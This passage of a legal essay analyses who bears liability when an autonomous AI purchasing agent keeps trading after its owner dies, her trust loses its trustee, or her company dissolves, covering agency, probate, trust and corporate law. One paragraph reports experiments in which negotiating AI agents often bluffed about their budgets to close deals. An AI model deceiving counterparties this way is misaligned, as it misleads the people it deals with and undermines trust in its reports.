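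Some older statutes are wider. A Florida provision in force in 2009 covered any agent appointed by "power of attorney or other authority", and bound the estate if the outsider dealt in good faith without knowing of the death. South Carolina limits its protection to acts within nine months of the death. The trader's agent ran for only 92 days, so it would fall within that limit. Proof might still be a problem, because South Carolina lets the agent settle the question of knowledge, in the absence of fraud, by swearing an affidavit, which software cannot do.

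### No human agent to sue

If a human intermediary lacked authority, the outsider may be able to sue him instead. English judges disagreed about whether this was fair to an intermediary who did not know his authority had ended. In *Smout v. Ilbery* (1842), a tradesman supplied goods to a woman after her husband had died in China but before the news reached her. The court held that she was not personally liable, because she had once had authority and had no means of learning that it had ended.

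*Yonge v. Toynbee* (1910) reached the opposite result. Solicitors had continued to defend a lawsuit for a client who, unknown to them, had become insane. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs themselves, because anyone who claims to act for another warrants that he has authority, and an honest mistake is no defense. Section 6.10 of the Restatement contains the same warranty, with exceptions where the principal ratifies the deal, the agent disclaims the warranty or the outsider knows the agent lacks authority. In the North Carolina case *Delius v. Cawthorn* (1829), the chief justice likewise thought that a person who made an informal contract in another's name without authority, and took the proceeds, could be sued on the contract.

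This liability gives the outsider a second defendant and gives the intermediary a reason to check whether his principal is still alive. An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it. The model provider and the hosting company never claimed to be buying stock on the trader's behalf, so the warranty does not obviously apply to them either.

The table compares the AI agent with an assistant who has not heard of the death, in cases where the supplier cannot get the goods back and the estate has not accepted them.

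| Rule | An assistant places the order | The AI agent places the order |
|---|---|---|
| Death ends authority at once | The assistant owes the supplier under *Yonge*, but not under *Smout* | The supplier bears the loss |
| Death ends authority on notice to the agent | The estate owes $12,000 | Unclear; the estate owes $12,000 if a court extends the rule to software |
| Apparent authority | The estate owes $12,000 if the trader gave the supplier reason to trust the assistant | The same, if software can have apparent authority |
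| Good faith under a power of attorney | The estate owes $12,000 if the assistant held one | The rule does not apply |

A regular supplier with a record of paid orders has a fair chance of collecting payment in a state that follows the newer rules. A new supplier probably does not, and its best hope is to recover the goods.

### The rule for bank payments

Under section 4-405 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a customer's death does not end a bank's authority to pay until the bank knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act on it. For 10 days after the date of death, even a bank that knows of the death may pay checks the customer wrote on or before that date, unless someone who claims an interest in the account orders it to stop.

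This rule is a sensible model for automatic acts because it depends on what one institution knows and allows time for the news to pass from the person who opens the mail to the payment system. A similar rule for AI agents could keep an agent's orders binding until the supplier knew of the owner's death and had time to stop accepting them.

As it stands, the section would not help the supplier much. It covers checks and similar instruments but not card payments, and it protects the bank but does not determine whether the customer owed the money. A bank payment for the stock on March 5 would not prove that the estate had a contract with the supplier.

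The 10-day allowance also applies only to payments the customer herself decided to make. A check that the trader wrote on February 27 could clear on March 5. The stock order is different because the trader had approved only the kind of purchase, and the agent chose the goods, the quantity and the price that morning.

### When the responsible human is dead

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing law can deal with autonomous software without making it a legal person. They separate an AI system's status, meaning whether it has rights and duties, from the question of whom the law treats as acting when the system does something. Courts have never needed to know what someone was thinking to answer the second question. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm against a man who said he had been joking, because his words and conduct indicated that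 he was serious. Courts also attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds.

On this argument, courts can attribute an AI agent's conduct to "identifiable human principals". For a contract, the test is whether the principal outwardly showed an intention to authorize that type of transaction. Giving vague instructions does not excuse the principal, because the more discretion they give the agent, the more of the risk they accept.

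Gervais and Nay also report two experiments. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to build a small web server despite missing software, blocked files and other faults. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over software licenses, pairs of agents always reached a deal, often after bluffing about their budgets and on terms that nobody had specified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction.

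These results suggest that an agent will keep buying stock for a dead trader if nothing stops it, but they are not evidence that she would still want the stock. All the obstacles in the first experiment were technical, and none gave the agent reason to think its goal no longer mattered to anyone.

Part of the argument still holds after the trader dies. She chose the agent, gave it her card and told it what to buy. Those facts would matter a good deal in a complaint about how she set it up, for instance without a spending limit or an end date.

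The argument is weaker for a new contract. A principal bears the risk of delegation partly because she can watch her agent, narrow its instructions or dismiss it. Gervais and Nay add that principals often understand their systems better than outsiders do. A dead principal can do none of this. The supplier could not supervise the agent or understand it any better, and the trader set up an agent that would outlast her, so there is a reasonable case for making her estate pay. But that case needs a rule that her authorization continues after her death. Section 3.07 of the Restatement provides such a rule for a legal agent who has no notice of the death, while *Weber v. Bridgman* rules it out.

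Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators and users. The trader was both deployer and user. The developers and integrators can still be found, but none of them agreed to buy $12,000 of stock.

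## What the estate and its personal representative must answer for

The supplier and the injured customer will both look first to the trader's estate, which is worth $50,000 and has no personal representative for the first 50 days after her death. The usual model for estate rules in the United States is the Uniform Probate Code, which states adopt and then alter. Massachusetts' version, *Probate of Wills and Administration*, includes official comments.

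### From death to appointment

Ownership of the trader's property passes at once to the people named in her will or, if she left no will, to her heirs. They take it subject to her creditors' rights, and they have no power to manage it for the estate. Under section 3-103, that power comes only with an official appointment. Until then, even the executor named in her will may do little more than carry out her written funeral instructions. Massachusetts also makes families wait seven days after a death for an informal appointment, which is the quicker kind, so even a well-organized family could not have obtained one in time to prevent the agent's March 5 order.

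A relative who steps in risks personal liability. In Massachusetts, anyone who "injuriously intermeddles" with a dead person's belongings is liable for the full value of what she takes and for any damage she causes. The trader's sister hardly injures the estate if she guesses the password and pauses the agent, but she may have to repay the money herself if she lets the agent spend what is in the wallet on stock that doesn't sell.

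In urgent cases, a court can appoint a special personal representative, who can keep a business going. In Massachusetts, the appointment usually lasts up to 90 days. But somebody has to ask the court for one, and in the example nobody knows that the agent exists.

The supplier can't sue the estate yet either, because Section 3-104 bars any action to enforce a claim against it until it has a representative. Under the Code, a creditor can seek an appointment 45 days after the death, here April 15, but the supplier would first have to persuade the court that someone who sold goods after the death counts as a creditor.

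Until a personal representative is appointed, the agent is spending money that belongs to the heirs and creditors. The future representative's own money is not at risk during this time, because a representative's duties begin only at appointment.

English law differs if there is a will. The executor's authority comes from the will itself and starts at death, so an executor who knew about the agent could lawfully stop it on March 1, although a hosting company would probably ask to see the court's grant of probate first. Without a will, nobody has an administrator's authority until the court grants it.

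### Accepting the good deals

Section 3-701 partly fills the gap retroactively. If the representative did something useful for the estate before his appointment, such as paying a storage bill, the law treats it as if he had done it afterward. This rule doesn't cover the agent's order, because the order was not his act, but he may ratify "acts on behalf of the estate done by others" if they would have been proper for a representative.

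"Others" presumably means people, so a court that treats the agent as an instrument might find that no other person acted. The official comment favors a broader reading, because it describes the sentence's purpose as removing technical doubts about acts before appointment. If ratification fails, the representative can still offer to buy the goods on the same terms.

He can choose which deals to ratify. Suppose the agent placed two orders in March, one for headphones that will sell at a profit and one for 3,000 rubber gloves. He can accept the headphones and decline the gloves, leaving the glove supplier with whatever claim it has under agency and contract law. But he can't split a single order, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires ratification to cover the whole transaction. If half the headphones are unsellable, he has to take all of them or none.

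The personal representative also cannot wait months to see how prices move before deciding whether to ratify a deal. A supplier who learns of the death can withdraw before ratification, and ratification fails if circumstances have changed so much that holding the supplier to the deal would be unfair.

### From appointment to discovery

From April 20, section 3-709 requires the representative to take control of the trader's property and protect it. Section 3-706 gives him three months, until July 20, to prepare an inventory. He finds the agent after 25 days, which seems reasonable, but the inventory deadline would not excuse him for failing to look. A careful representative would read her card statements and cloud bills in the first week. He would also ask who was sending any parcels that were still leaving her storage unit in late April.

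The estate's money is still at risk during this period, but the personal representative risks his own money only if he is personally at fault, for example because he ignored a letter from the hosting company.

Under section 3-108, the first appointment of a personal representative generally has to begin within three years of the death. Someone appointed later can possess the property only as far as needed to confirm who inherited it, and creditors can no longer present claims, except for the expenses of administration. An idle agent could keep running past the three-year limit on the money in the trader's wallet. If it were found in the fourth year, the heirs would have to deal with it as its owners, because no representative could take it over for the estate.

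### Access to an account and control of an agent

To stop a hosted agent, the representative usually needs help from the companies that hold the trader's accounts. What they owe him depends on the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model law that most states have adopted. (The Commission is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws under a newer name.)

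The act ranks the trader's instructions. A choice she made in a company's online tool comes first, as long as the tool let her change it at any time. Her will or a similar document comes second. If she left no instructions, the terms of service apply, and the act's default rules cover whatever the terms leave out. So if she named her brother in the online tool and her accountant in her will, her brother gets the data from that account.

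According to IEEE (2026), Apple, Facebook and Google let users name a legacy contact who can, for example, download data or post on a profile. This arrangement is more useful for photographs than for a purchasing agent. The personal blog veda.ng reports that OpenAI offers no such tool. If so, a ChatGPT user would have to put her instructions in a will.

Even a representative at the top of this ranking may not get control of the agent. The act covers electronic records, and according to an official comment, access to a bank account's records does not include authority to move the money. That authority has to come from probate and banking law. The company may also choose to give him full access, partial access or only a copy of the data. A copy of the agent's logs would show him what it had bought but would not let him stop it from buying more. To read its emails with suppliers, he would also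 need a court order or proof that the trader had consented. Otherwise he would get only a list of who wrote to whom and when.

He can instead send the company the death certificate and proof of his appointment and ask it to close the account. The model act suggests giving the company up to 60 days to comply. If he asked on May 15, the account might stay open until July 14, six weeks after the agent stops in the example.

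A running agent could complicate a request to close an account. The company may refuse if it is aware of lawful access to the account after it received the request. This exception presumably protects other people who share the account, but an agent that logs in every half hour could be mistaken for one of them. The company may also notify the user of the request, but the agent might be the only one reading her inbox.

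The representative has more freedom with the trader's own computer. The act makes him an authorized user of her devices and of whatever is stored on them. If the agent runs on her laptop, he can switch the agent off as soon as he finds it.

The agent can keep spending with its own copy of the wallet key, so the representative should move the $40,000 to a new wallet as soon as he has the key. If the only copy is on the hosting company's server, closing the account before he moves the money could destroy the key and lose four-fifths of the estate. Riordan (2024) finds that representatives, lawyers and judges have little precedent on managing digital assets.

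### Stopping the agent or letting it trade

Suppose the agent is making $3,000 a month when the representative learns of it on May 15. Section 3-715 allows him to continue an unincorporated business for up to four months from his appointment, if that is a reasonable way to preserve its value, including goodwill. *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, 2025) has the same limit. He therefore has until August 20, unless a court gives him longer or he turns the business into a company.

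The representative may have good reasons to continue trading. Customers have paid for goods that nobody has shipped, and a seller who disappears from a marketplace loses her rating and perhaps her account. If he intends to sell the business, a buyer would pay for both. The agent may also be carrying out contracts the trader made while she was alive. The representative can perform those or refuse to, but the other party keeps its right to damages. A Colorado treatise, vLex's *Special Cases*, advises getting a court order to reduce the risk of either choice, unless the will clearly gives him the power.

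The case for stopping is stronger in this example. The agent would make $12,000 in profit over four months, and another injury like the one in April would cost $90,000. Letting it trade would lose money on average if the chance of such an injury over those months were more than about 13%, and the agent has already caused one. The heirs might still want it to continue. If the estate owes $102,000 and has $50,000, they will inherit nothing unless the agent makes more than $52,000, and any further loss would fall on the creditors. Under section 3-703, the representative has to respect the creditors' rights as well as the heirs' interests.

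He can also pause software and restart it, which he could not easily do with a shop and its staff. A sensible first step is to block new purchases and sales, have a person check and ship orders customers have already paid for, and ask the court before restarting anything. In *A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents*, omodaka9375 proposes building a similar pause into the agent. Once a designated person confirmed the death, the agent would pause its discretionary work but keep critical tasks running for a grace period. That would have helped in March, when the estate had no representative, but only if somebody had confirmed the trader's death to the agent.

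According to the teaching site LawShelf, prudent management by a representative does not include speculative investments. An agent that buys meme coins should therefore stop at once, even if its trades have been profitable.

### When the representative pays personally

The order and the injury both happened before April 20, so the representative is not personally liable for either. He risks personal liability mainly for what the agent does after May 15.

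The Maine Legislature's *Individual liability of personal representative* follows the Code on contracts. A personal representative is not personally liable on a contract he properly makes for the estate, unless the contract says otherwise or he fails to reveal his role and identify the estate in it. An agent still running on its old settings orders goods in the dead trader's name, so its orders neither reveal the representative's role nor identify the estate. If he knowingly leaves the agent on and it orders another $5,000 of stock on May 25, the supplier has a good argument that he owes the $5,000 himself.

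To avoid that, he would have to change the account details and the agent's instructions so that every order named the estate and him as its representative. He can't simply keep using her login, because the digital-assets act forbids him to use his access to impersonate her. The act also doesn't always require a company to let him take over her agreement with it. He may therefore have to open new accounts to continue the business lawfully.

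For injuries, the test is personal fault, so the reason for the delay from May 15 to June 1 matters. If he had no password, wrote to the hosting company on May 16 and followed up every few days, he is probably not at fault for a defective item the agent sold on May 25. If he could have paused the agent but left it running for the income, he probably is.

A personal representative can't easily blame the software. Section 3-715 lets a representative employ "persons", including agents and investment advisers, and act on their recommendations without investigating independently. An AI agent is not a person, so the representative should not count on that protection. Bloomberg Government describes such an agent's fiduciary duty as "ultimately a system prompt", meaning written instructions that no court can enforce against the agent.

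Even before a loss occurs, heirs and creditors can ask the court to forbid a particular act, such as letting the agent make new purchases, or to remove the representative.

Before statutes like the Code, according to the Massachusetts comments, a representative was personally liable on contracts he made for the estate unless he expressly excluded that liability, though he could recover from the estate what he paid. English law is still broadly similar. An English executor who keeps the agent trading is personally liable to its suppliers and bears the loss if the estate can't reimburse him.

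### Whether the claims are valid and in time

The supplier's claim depends on whether the March 5 order binds the estate. The Code lets people claim against an estate for obligations that arise from owning or controlling its property, and for torts committed in the course of administration. The agent sold the injured customer the faulty item ten days before administration began with the representative's appointment, so the customer would have to argue that the item belonged to the estate, or that the trader had been negligent while she was alive, for instance by letting the agent sell goods without any safety check. The second argument looks stronger because it rests on something a person did. If either succeeds in Maine, the Maine Legislature's *Damages limited to actual damages* rules out punitive damages.

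Massachusetts wrote its own deadlines for creditors. Maine's are closer to the model, and the Maine Legislature's *Limitations on presentation of claims* sets separate deadlines for claims that arise at or after death. A creditor whose claim rests on a contract with the representative has four months from the date the representative's payment or other performance was due. For any other claim, the deadline is four months after it arose or nine months after the death, whichever is later. If the item injured the customer on the day of the sale, both she and the supplier have until December 1. If it injured her on November 20, she has until March 20 of the next year.

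Ratification could shorten the supplier's time. If the representative ratified the order and agreed to pay by June 30, a court might treat the order as a contract with him, which would make the deadline October 30.

### Dividing $50,000 among $102,000 of claims

When an estate can't pay everyone, the Code sets the order of payment. Administration costs come first, then funeral expenses. Certain taxes, medical bills from the last illness and some debts to the state follow. Other creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. vLex's *Insolvent Estates* derives that rule from the Code's ban on preferring one claim over another in the same class, while the Texas Estates Code's *Payment When Assets Insufficient to Pay Claims of Same Class* requires it expressly.

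The supplier and the customer would normally both be in the last group. If the estate had no other debts or costs, each would receive about 49 cents on the dollar. A more realistic example would include $8,000 in funeral and administration costs. The table applies only if the agent has spent none of the $50,000, and it leaves out the value of the stock.

| Case | Supplier receives | Customer receives |
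|---|---|---|
| Both claims allowed, no other costs | $5,882 | $44,118 |
| Both claims allowed, after $8,000 of costs | $4,941 | $37,059 |
| The same, but the order counts as a cost of administration | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Only the injury claim allowed, after $8,000 of costs | $0 | $42,000 |

In every case the heirs receive nothing, and the customer is at least $45,000 short unless insurance covers the injury or she can recover from a developer or host.

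The third case is a reason to be careful about ratifying. A contract that the representative makes while managing the estate generally counts as a cost of administration, and the supplier could argue that a ratified order does too. The supplier would then be paid in full before the customer received anything. Without ratification, the order might not bind the estate, as in the fourth case, where the customer receives $42,000. Ratification would leave her with less than that unless the stock sold for at least $12,000 after expenses.

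The representative also takes a risk by paying early. Suppose he pays the supplier's $12,000 invoice in May to keep a good trading relationship, and the customer's claim arrives in July. In the second case the supplier should have received only $4,941, so the customer is short $7,059. Under section 3-807, the representative may have to make up the difference himself if he paid before the deadline for claims without arranging for a refund. Massachusetts requires a representative who expects a shortfall to tell the court, which then orders how to divide the money.

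## Agents that manage trust property

In the trust version of the example, the goods and the $40,000 wallet are trust property, which leaves $10,000 in the trader's own estate. The dates and the two claims stay the same.

A traditional trust is not a legal person, so the trustee is the party to its contracts and lawsuits. A supplier that sells to a family trust is legally dealing with the trustee. By contrast, a statutory trust, such as one formed by filing a certificate with the state of Delaware, can own property and sue and be sued in its own name, much like a company. If its only trustee dies, the trust is still the supplier's customer, but there may be nobody with authority to pay the invoice.

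### Who pays a trust's debts

At common law, a trustee was personally liable on contracts she made for the trust, but could repay herself from trust property. English law still works this way. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law in effect in 36 US states according to Jotwell, gives trustees more protection.

Under section 1010, a trustee is not personally liable on a contract she properly makes for the trust if the contract shows that she is acting as trustee. Signing "as trustee" or mentioning the trust is enough. This rule is easier to meet than the one for a personal representative, who must also identify the estate. An AI agent could meet it if its account with the supplier were in the trustee's name "as trustee". The trustee is personally liable for injuries only if she was at fault. Creditors can still bring claims against her as trustee and collect from the trust property.

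If the agent ordered stock in February through an account in the trader's own name, the trader personally owes the supplier, but section 709 lets her recover the money from the trust if the expense was proper. If it was improper, she can recover only enough to stop the trust from profiting at her expense. For example, if the order was an improper purchase of $900 of rubber gloves and the trust resold them for $200, she could recover at most $200.

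### Delegation or the trustee's own act

Under section 807 of the Code, a trustee may delegate tasks that a prudent trustee with similar skills would delegate. She has to take reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and reviewing its work. If she does, she is not liable to the beneficiaries for what the agent does.

Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that an AI system can probably be such an agent. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law on trust investments with the same three requirements, does not define "agent". Courts have looked at how carefully the trustee delegated rather than at who did the work, and Palkowski found no statute that rules out AI.

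Section 807 also protects the beneficiaries, which this argument leaves out. An agent that accepts delegated work owes the trust a duty of care and submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. Software can't owe a duty or submit to a court. If it counted as a delegate, a careful trustee would escape liability and the beneficiaries would have nobody to sue instead. It makes more sense to treat what the software does as the trustee's own act.

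Brown (2025), in *AI and trusteeship*, reaches a similar conclusion about English law, which he reads as assuming that a delegate is a legal person. He thinks AI can do operational work, such as keeping records, but cannot hold a trustee's discretion. Section 11 of the *Trustee Act 2000* supports this reading by allowing trustees to authorize "any person" as their agent. In non-charitable trusts, it also bars trustees from delegating decisions about whether or how to distribute trust assets.

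The choice between these views matters less than it seems for a careful trustee. Even if the agent's acts are her own, the Code requires prudence rather than success, and she does not have to make up a loss unless she breached a duty. The choice matters more when a company runs the AI for her, because the company can be the delegate and the beneficiaries can sue it. Tracz argues in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule* (2026) that when a trustee delegates to an investment firm, reasonable care includes knowing whether the firm uses AI, and that she should cover its use in the terms of the delegation and in her periodic reviews.

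Palkowski's account of what care requires can also guide a trustee who runs the agent herself. Before choosing a system, she should look at its track record, data sources and risk controls, though an opaque model makes it harder to prove that she chose well. Her instructions should specify what the agent may do alone and reserve major decisions for her. For the trader, that could mean a limit of $2,000 per order, a list of approved suppliers and a rule that a person must approve any product that could hurt someone. She should review results regularly and whenever the vendor changes the model. With these limits, the agent could not have placed the March 5 order on its own.

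Section 22 of the *Trustee Act 2000* requires English trustees to keep an agent's arrangements under review for as long as it acts for the trust, and to consider stepping in when circumstances call for it. But if the only trustee dies, nobody is left in office to carry out that review.

### When the only trustee dies, resigns or loses capacity

When a sole trustee dies, who receives legal title to the trust property depends on the jurisdiction. Traditionally, title passes to the trustee's personal representative, who must keep the property separate from the trustee's own estate. In New York, it passes to the court. The beneficiaries' rights continue in either case, but the transfer of title does not put anyone in charge of the AI agent.

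If a trust has no trustee left, section 704 of the Uniform Trust Code requires that the vacancy be filled. For a trust that is not a charity, the first choice is the successor named in the trust's terms. If there is none, the qualified beneficiaries, roughly those now entitled to benefit and those next in line, can choose one unanimously. If they don't, a court appoints one.

This can be much faster than probate. If the trust names the trader's accountant as trustee, he can take office without going to court by starting to act in that role. He can also protect the property without accepting the job, provided he then sends a beneficiary his refusal within a reasonable time. An accountant who heard of the death on March 2 could have paused the agent on March 3 and turned down the job a week later. The hosting company might still refuse to deal with him if the trader had opened the account in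 her own name.

What happens before a successor takes over depends on why the trustee left.

| Reason | When the office becomes vacant | Who must look after the agent in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | After at least 30 days' notice, or with a court's approval | The outgoing trustee |
| Incapacity | When a court appoints a guardian or conservator for her | Nobody, unless the court appoints someone |
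| Death | Immediately | Nobody, unless the court appoints someone |

A trustee who resigns keeps her duties, and the powers she needs to protect the property, until she hands it over. According to the official comment to section 707, the personal representative of a trustee who dies does not have to finish the trustee's work, and neither does the guardian or conservator of a trustee who has lost capacity. A trustee with dementia may also remain in office for months before anyone asks a court to act, while her AI agent continues to trade.

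English law comes closer to filling the gap after a death. When a sole trustee dies, her personal representative may use her powers as trustee until new trustees take over, and can usually appoint the new trustees. But an executor gets the interim powers only after obtaining probate, so those powers would not have helped on March 5.

An old rule of equity holds that a trust does not fail for want of a trustee. The property stays in trust and a court will find someone to manage it unless, as rarely happens, the founder wanted only one particular person to do so. The rule keeps the beneficiaries from losing their property when a trustee dies, but it doesn't supply a new trustee that day, and a court generally won't appoint one until somebody asks. The court can also appoint a special fiduciary, a temporary manager with limited tasks, but someone still has to know that one is needed.

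The vacancy is easier to miss because the trust's money is in a cryptocurrency wallet. A trustee normally has to make sure that the records of a bank or other outsider show the trust's interest in its property. The Code relaxes this requirement where it isn't feasible, and the official comment gives bearer bonds as an example. A wallet is similar, so the trader's executor could find the $40,000, assume it belonged to the trader and use it to pay her debts. A cotrustee with a separate login would prevent most of these problems, because section 703 allows the remaining trustee to keep managing the trust.

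### The March order and the April sale

The supplier's position depends partly on whether it has been paid. Section 1012 protects someone who gives value to a former trustee in good faith, without knowing that she has left office. The official comments treat a trustee who has died as a former trustee. If the agent paid $12,000 from the wallet on March 5, the supplier can probably keep the money, provided a court accepts that dealing with the trader's software counts as dealing with the trader.

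The section protects the supplier from liability but does not plainly give it a claim, which it needs if it shipped on credit. Section 1013 might provide one. A trustee can give a supplier a certification of trust, a short signed statement that names the acting trustee and her powers. Anyone who relies on it in good faith can enforce the transaction against the trust property as if the statement were correct. A supplier with a certification from January would argue that it was still relying on it in March. The new trustee would reply that the certification showed only who was in office in January. As with an estate, the supplier's position improves if the new trustee keeps and sells the stock.

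The injured customer can bring her $90,000 claim against whoever becomes trustee, in his role as trustee, even though he was not in office on April 10 and did nothing wrong. Section 1010 allows such claims for obligations that arise from owning or controlling trust property. If she wins, she can collect from the trust's $40,000 and any stock. She can reach the trader's own $10,000 only if she proves that the trader was personally at fault. Even if both claims succeed and nobody else takes a share, the cash covers only $50,000 of her loss.

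The beneficiaries may also want to recover from the trader's estate if she set the agent up carelessly. They would normally have up to five years from her death to sue for breach of trust, but according to the official comment, the deadline for claims against an estate can bar their suit sooner.

### An AI system as trustee

One way to avoid leaving an agent unsupervised when a human trustee dies is to make the AI the trustee. According to Brown's summary of *Trust Law and AI*, Reyes (2024) thinks an AI could be an acceptable trustee for an express trust (one that somebody sets up deliberately), and that it would be cheaper and more consistent than a person. Under his proposal, human "protectors" would assist the AI, and contract law would deal with programming errors. Brown also discusses Gudkov, who describes AI as a "quasi-person" to whom people could assign fiduciary duties, and Li, who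 sees a role for AI fiduciaries on company boards but insists on keeping a human involved.

Brown's main objection is that an AI has no legal personality, so it cannot own the property or answer for a breach. He also doubts its judgment. In one of his examples, a beneficiary of an English estate was entitled to 46/80ths of the shares in a hotel company and asked for the shares themselves. They would have given him control of the company, and so more than his fair share of its value. The court had the trustees sell the shares instead. Brown thinks current AI could not make this kind of decision, which seems doubtful, because a current model could well notice that a controlling stake is worth extra. His accountability objection is much harder to answer, because a model that got the decision wrong would have no money to compensate the other beneficiaries.

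In 1992, Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* considered insurance as an answer to that problem. Insurance could pay for some mistakes, but somebody has to buy the policy, renew it and deal with claims. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks makes a different case for applying fiduciary ideas to AI. Companies now market these systems as advisers and agents, and he thinks they encourage the kind of delegation and reliance that fiduciary law has always required. That may be a good reason to impose duties of loyalty on somebody, but it doesn't allow software to hold title to a wallet.

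In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025), Murphy describes an AI trained on the emails, journals and opinions of a trust's founder, known as the settlor, so that it can make decisions as the founder would have. He accepts that the AI probably cannot be a trustee today, so he proposes that a limited liability company (LLC) be the trustee, with an operating agreement that requires a human manager to follow the AI's directions.

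A manager who has to follow the AI's directions isn't much of a safeguard against its errors, though Murphy presents the manager as one. The manager needs a right to refuse, and a trustee that followed a harmful direction could still be liable for breach of trust. Murphy also suggests making the AI a "trust director", which can instruct the trustee. Section 808 of the Code allows a "person" to hold this power, and that person is normally liable for losses from a breach of duty. If the director is software, the trustee probably could not rely on that section and would itself have to answer for the decision.

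The LLC survives its founder. But if its only manager dies, the AI may keep issuing directions that nobody has authority to carry out. If it has the passwords, it may carry them out itself. Murphy raises other concerns, including that so much control after death could bring the trust back into the founder's taxable estate.

### A purpose trust that keeps an agent running

A founder could instead leave money to a human trustee or a bank with instructions to keep the agent running. This would be a purpose trust, which exists to carry out a task and has no beneficiaries. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026), Crawford concludes that trusts to maintain AI companions are most likely valid.

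Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code allows noncharitable purpose trusts, with a suggested 21-year limit on enforcement for states to adopt. The founder can name an enforcer to make sure the trustee follows the terms, and a court can appoint one if the founder doesn't. English courts mostly refuse to uphold such trusts, with a few exceptions such as trusts for the care of graves and animals.

The table compares a purpose trust with the two ways of putting an AI in charge.

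| Question | AI as trustee | LLC as trustee, directed by AI | Purpose trust with a human or bank trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds title? | Nobody, because the AI cannot | The LLC | The trustee |
| Who owes loyalty? | Nobody a court can hold to it | The LLC | The trustee, who must serve the purpose |
| Whom can a court remove? | No one; it could order whoever controls the AI to stop it | The LLC | The trustee |
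| Who pays damages? | No trustee can | The LLC if it is at fault; otherwise only the trust property | The trustee if at fault; otherwise only the trust property |

The purpose trust is the most workable arrangement because a person or a bank remains responsible. It suits a companion better than a purchasing agent, because a companion mostly costs money to run, while a purchasing agent makes contracts with strangers and can injure them. The enforcer's job is to see that the money goes to the agent, not to protect its suppliers and customers. Crawford argues that trusts traditionally required a beneficiary so that someone with a legal claim would watch the trustee. She wants purpose trusts to have stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and a cap on the resources they can tie up.

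Running an agent for the full 21 years at $1 an hour would cost about $184,000, not counting investment returns or purchases. If the founder leaves much more than the agent needs, a court can release the excess, which normally goes to her heirs or the people named in her will. A court could also refuse to enforce a purpose it considers capricious, and keeping a reselling business going for its own sake might qualify.

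A founder who still wants such a trust should choose a bank or at least two trustees, so that one death doesn't leave the agent unsupervised again. She should also give them the power to pause the agent and money for liability insurance. The 21-year limit only ends anyone's power to enforce the trust and doesn't switch off the agent, so the trustee still has to cancel the server and empty the wallet.

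## Agents of dissolved companies and abandoned DAOs

In the company version of the example, the trader is still alive, but her company dissolves on March 1. She was its only director and shareholder, and it owned the goods and the $40,000 wallet until then. The $12,000 order on March 5 and the $90,000 injury from the April 10 sale stay the same. She can stop the agent at any time if she remembers it exists.

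A dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up its affairs in most US states but not in the UK, so whether the supplier still has a customer depends on the law governing the company. Many of those states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template from the American Bar Association, while Delaware has its own statute.

### Winding up and new business

Section 278, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for three years, or longer if the state's Court of Chancery allows. In that time it can bring and defend lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what is left, but it cannot continue "the business for which the corporation was organized". Section 14.05 of the Model Business Corporation Act also bars a dissolved corporation from continuing its ordinary business, but sets no three-year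 end date.

The agent's sale of goods the company already owns is part of winding up, because it turns the company's property into cash, but its $12,000 order of stock for resale is new business. The order might have counted as winding up if the company had needed the goods for customers who had already paid. An agent still working from its February instructions has no reason to distinguish winding up from new business.

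The order may bind the company even though it was new business. Under both Delaware law and the Model Act, a corporation's act is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. The company could reply that the agent had no authority. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's actual authority generally ends when a company starts to close, even if the agent has no notice, whereas an individual's death ends it only once the agent has notice. The supplier would then have to rely on apparent authority. The supplier's case is stronger than it would be against a dead trader's estate, because the company still exists and has a director who could have told suppliers that it was closing.

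### Who pays for a company that is winding up

The company pays first. If both claims succeed and it has no other debts, the supplier and the injured customer share the $40,000 in proportion to their claims, so the supplier receives $4,706 and the customer $35,294.

Suppose the trader had already paid the $40,000 to herself as shareholder. Section 282 limits what claimants can recover from a shareholder to her share of the claim or the amount she received, whichever is less. As the only shareholder, she could have to return up to $40,000. Now suppose two equal shareholders had each received $20,000. If a supplier had the only claim, it could recover $6,000 from each. If a customer had the only claim, the customer could recover $20,000 from each and would lose the remaining $50,000 of the claim.

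Directors of a Delaware company are not personally liable to its claimants if the company follows either of two procedures when it closes. In the longer one, the company writes to everyone known to have a claim, publishes a notice and allows at least 60 days for replies. It also asks the court how much to set aside for claims likely to arise within five years, a period the court can extend to ten. In the shorter one, it adopts a plan to pay the claims it knows of and provide for those likely to arise within ten years.

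How much a company must set aside for future claims depends partly on the facts it knows. A director who knows an agent is still selling goods should therefore allow for the injuries it might cause. The customer could also bring a claim against the trader personally, arguing that she was careless to leave the agent on.

The Model Act's procedure is similar, although states alter the details. Under section 14.06, a company can give known claimants a deadline of at least 120 days. Section 14.07 lets it publish a notice to everyone else, who then have three years to sue. These include people whose claims arise from events after dissolution, such as the supplier and the customer here. The three years don't start until the company publishes the notice. Section 14.08 lets a court decide how much to set aside for future claims, and section 14.09 requires directors to pay or provide for claims before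 distributing money to shareholders. The limit on what shareholders must return is the same as Delaware's.

The case is harder when an agent injures someone in the fifth year after its Delaware company dissolved. In *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy*, a 2013 asbestos case, the Delaware Supreme Court found no general time limit on claims against a dissolved corporation. But after the winding-up period, a new lawsuit needs a receiver or trustee to act for the company. Any creditor can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint one.

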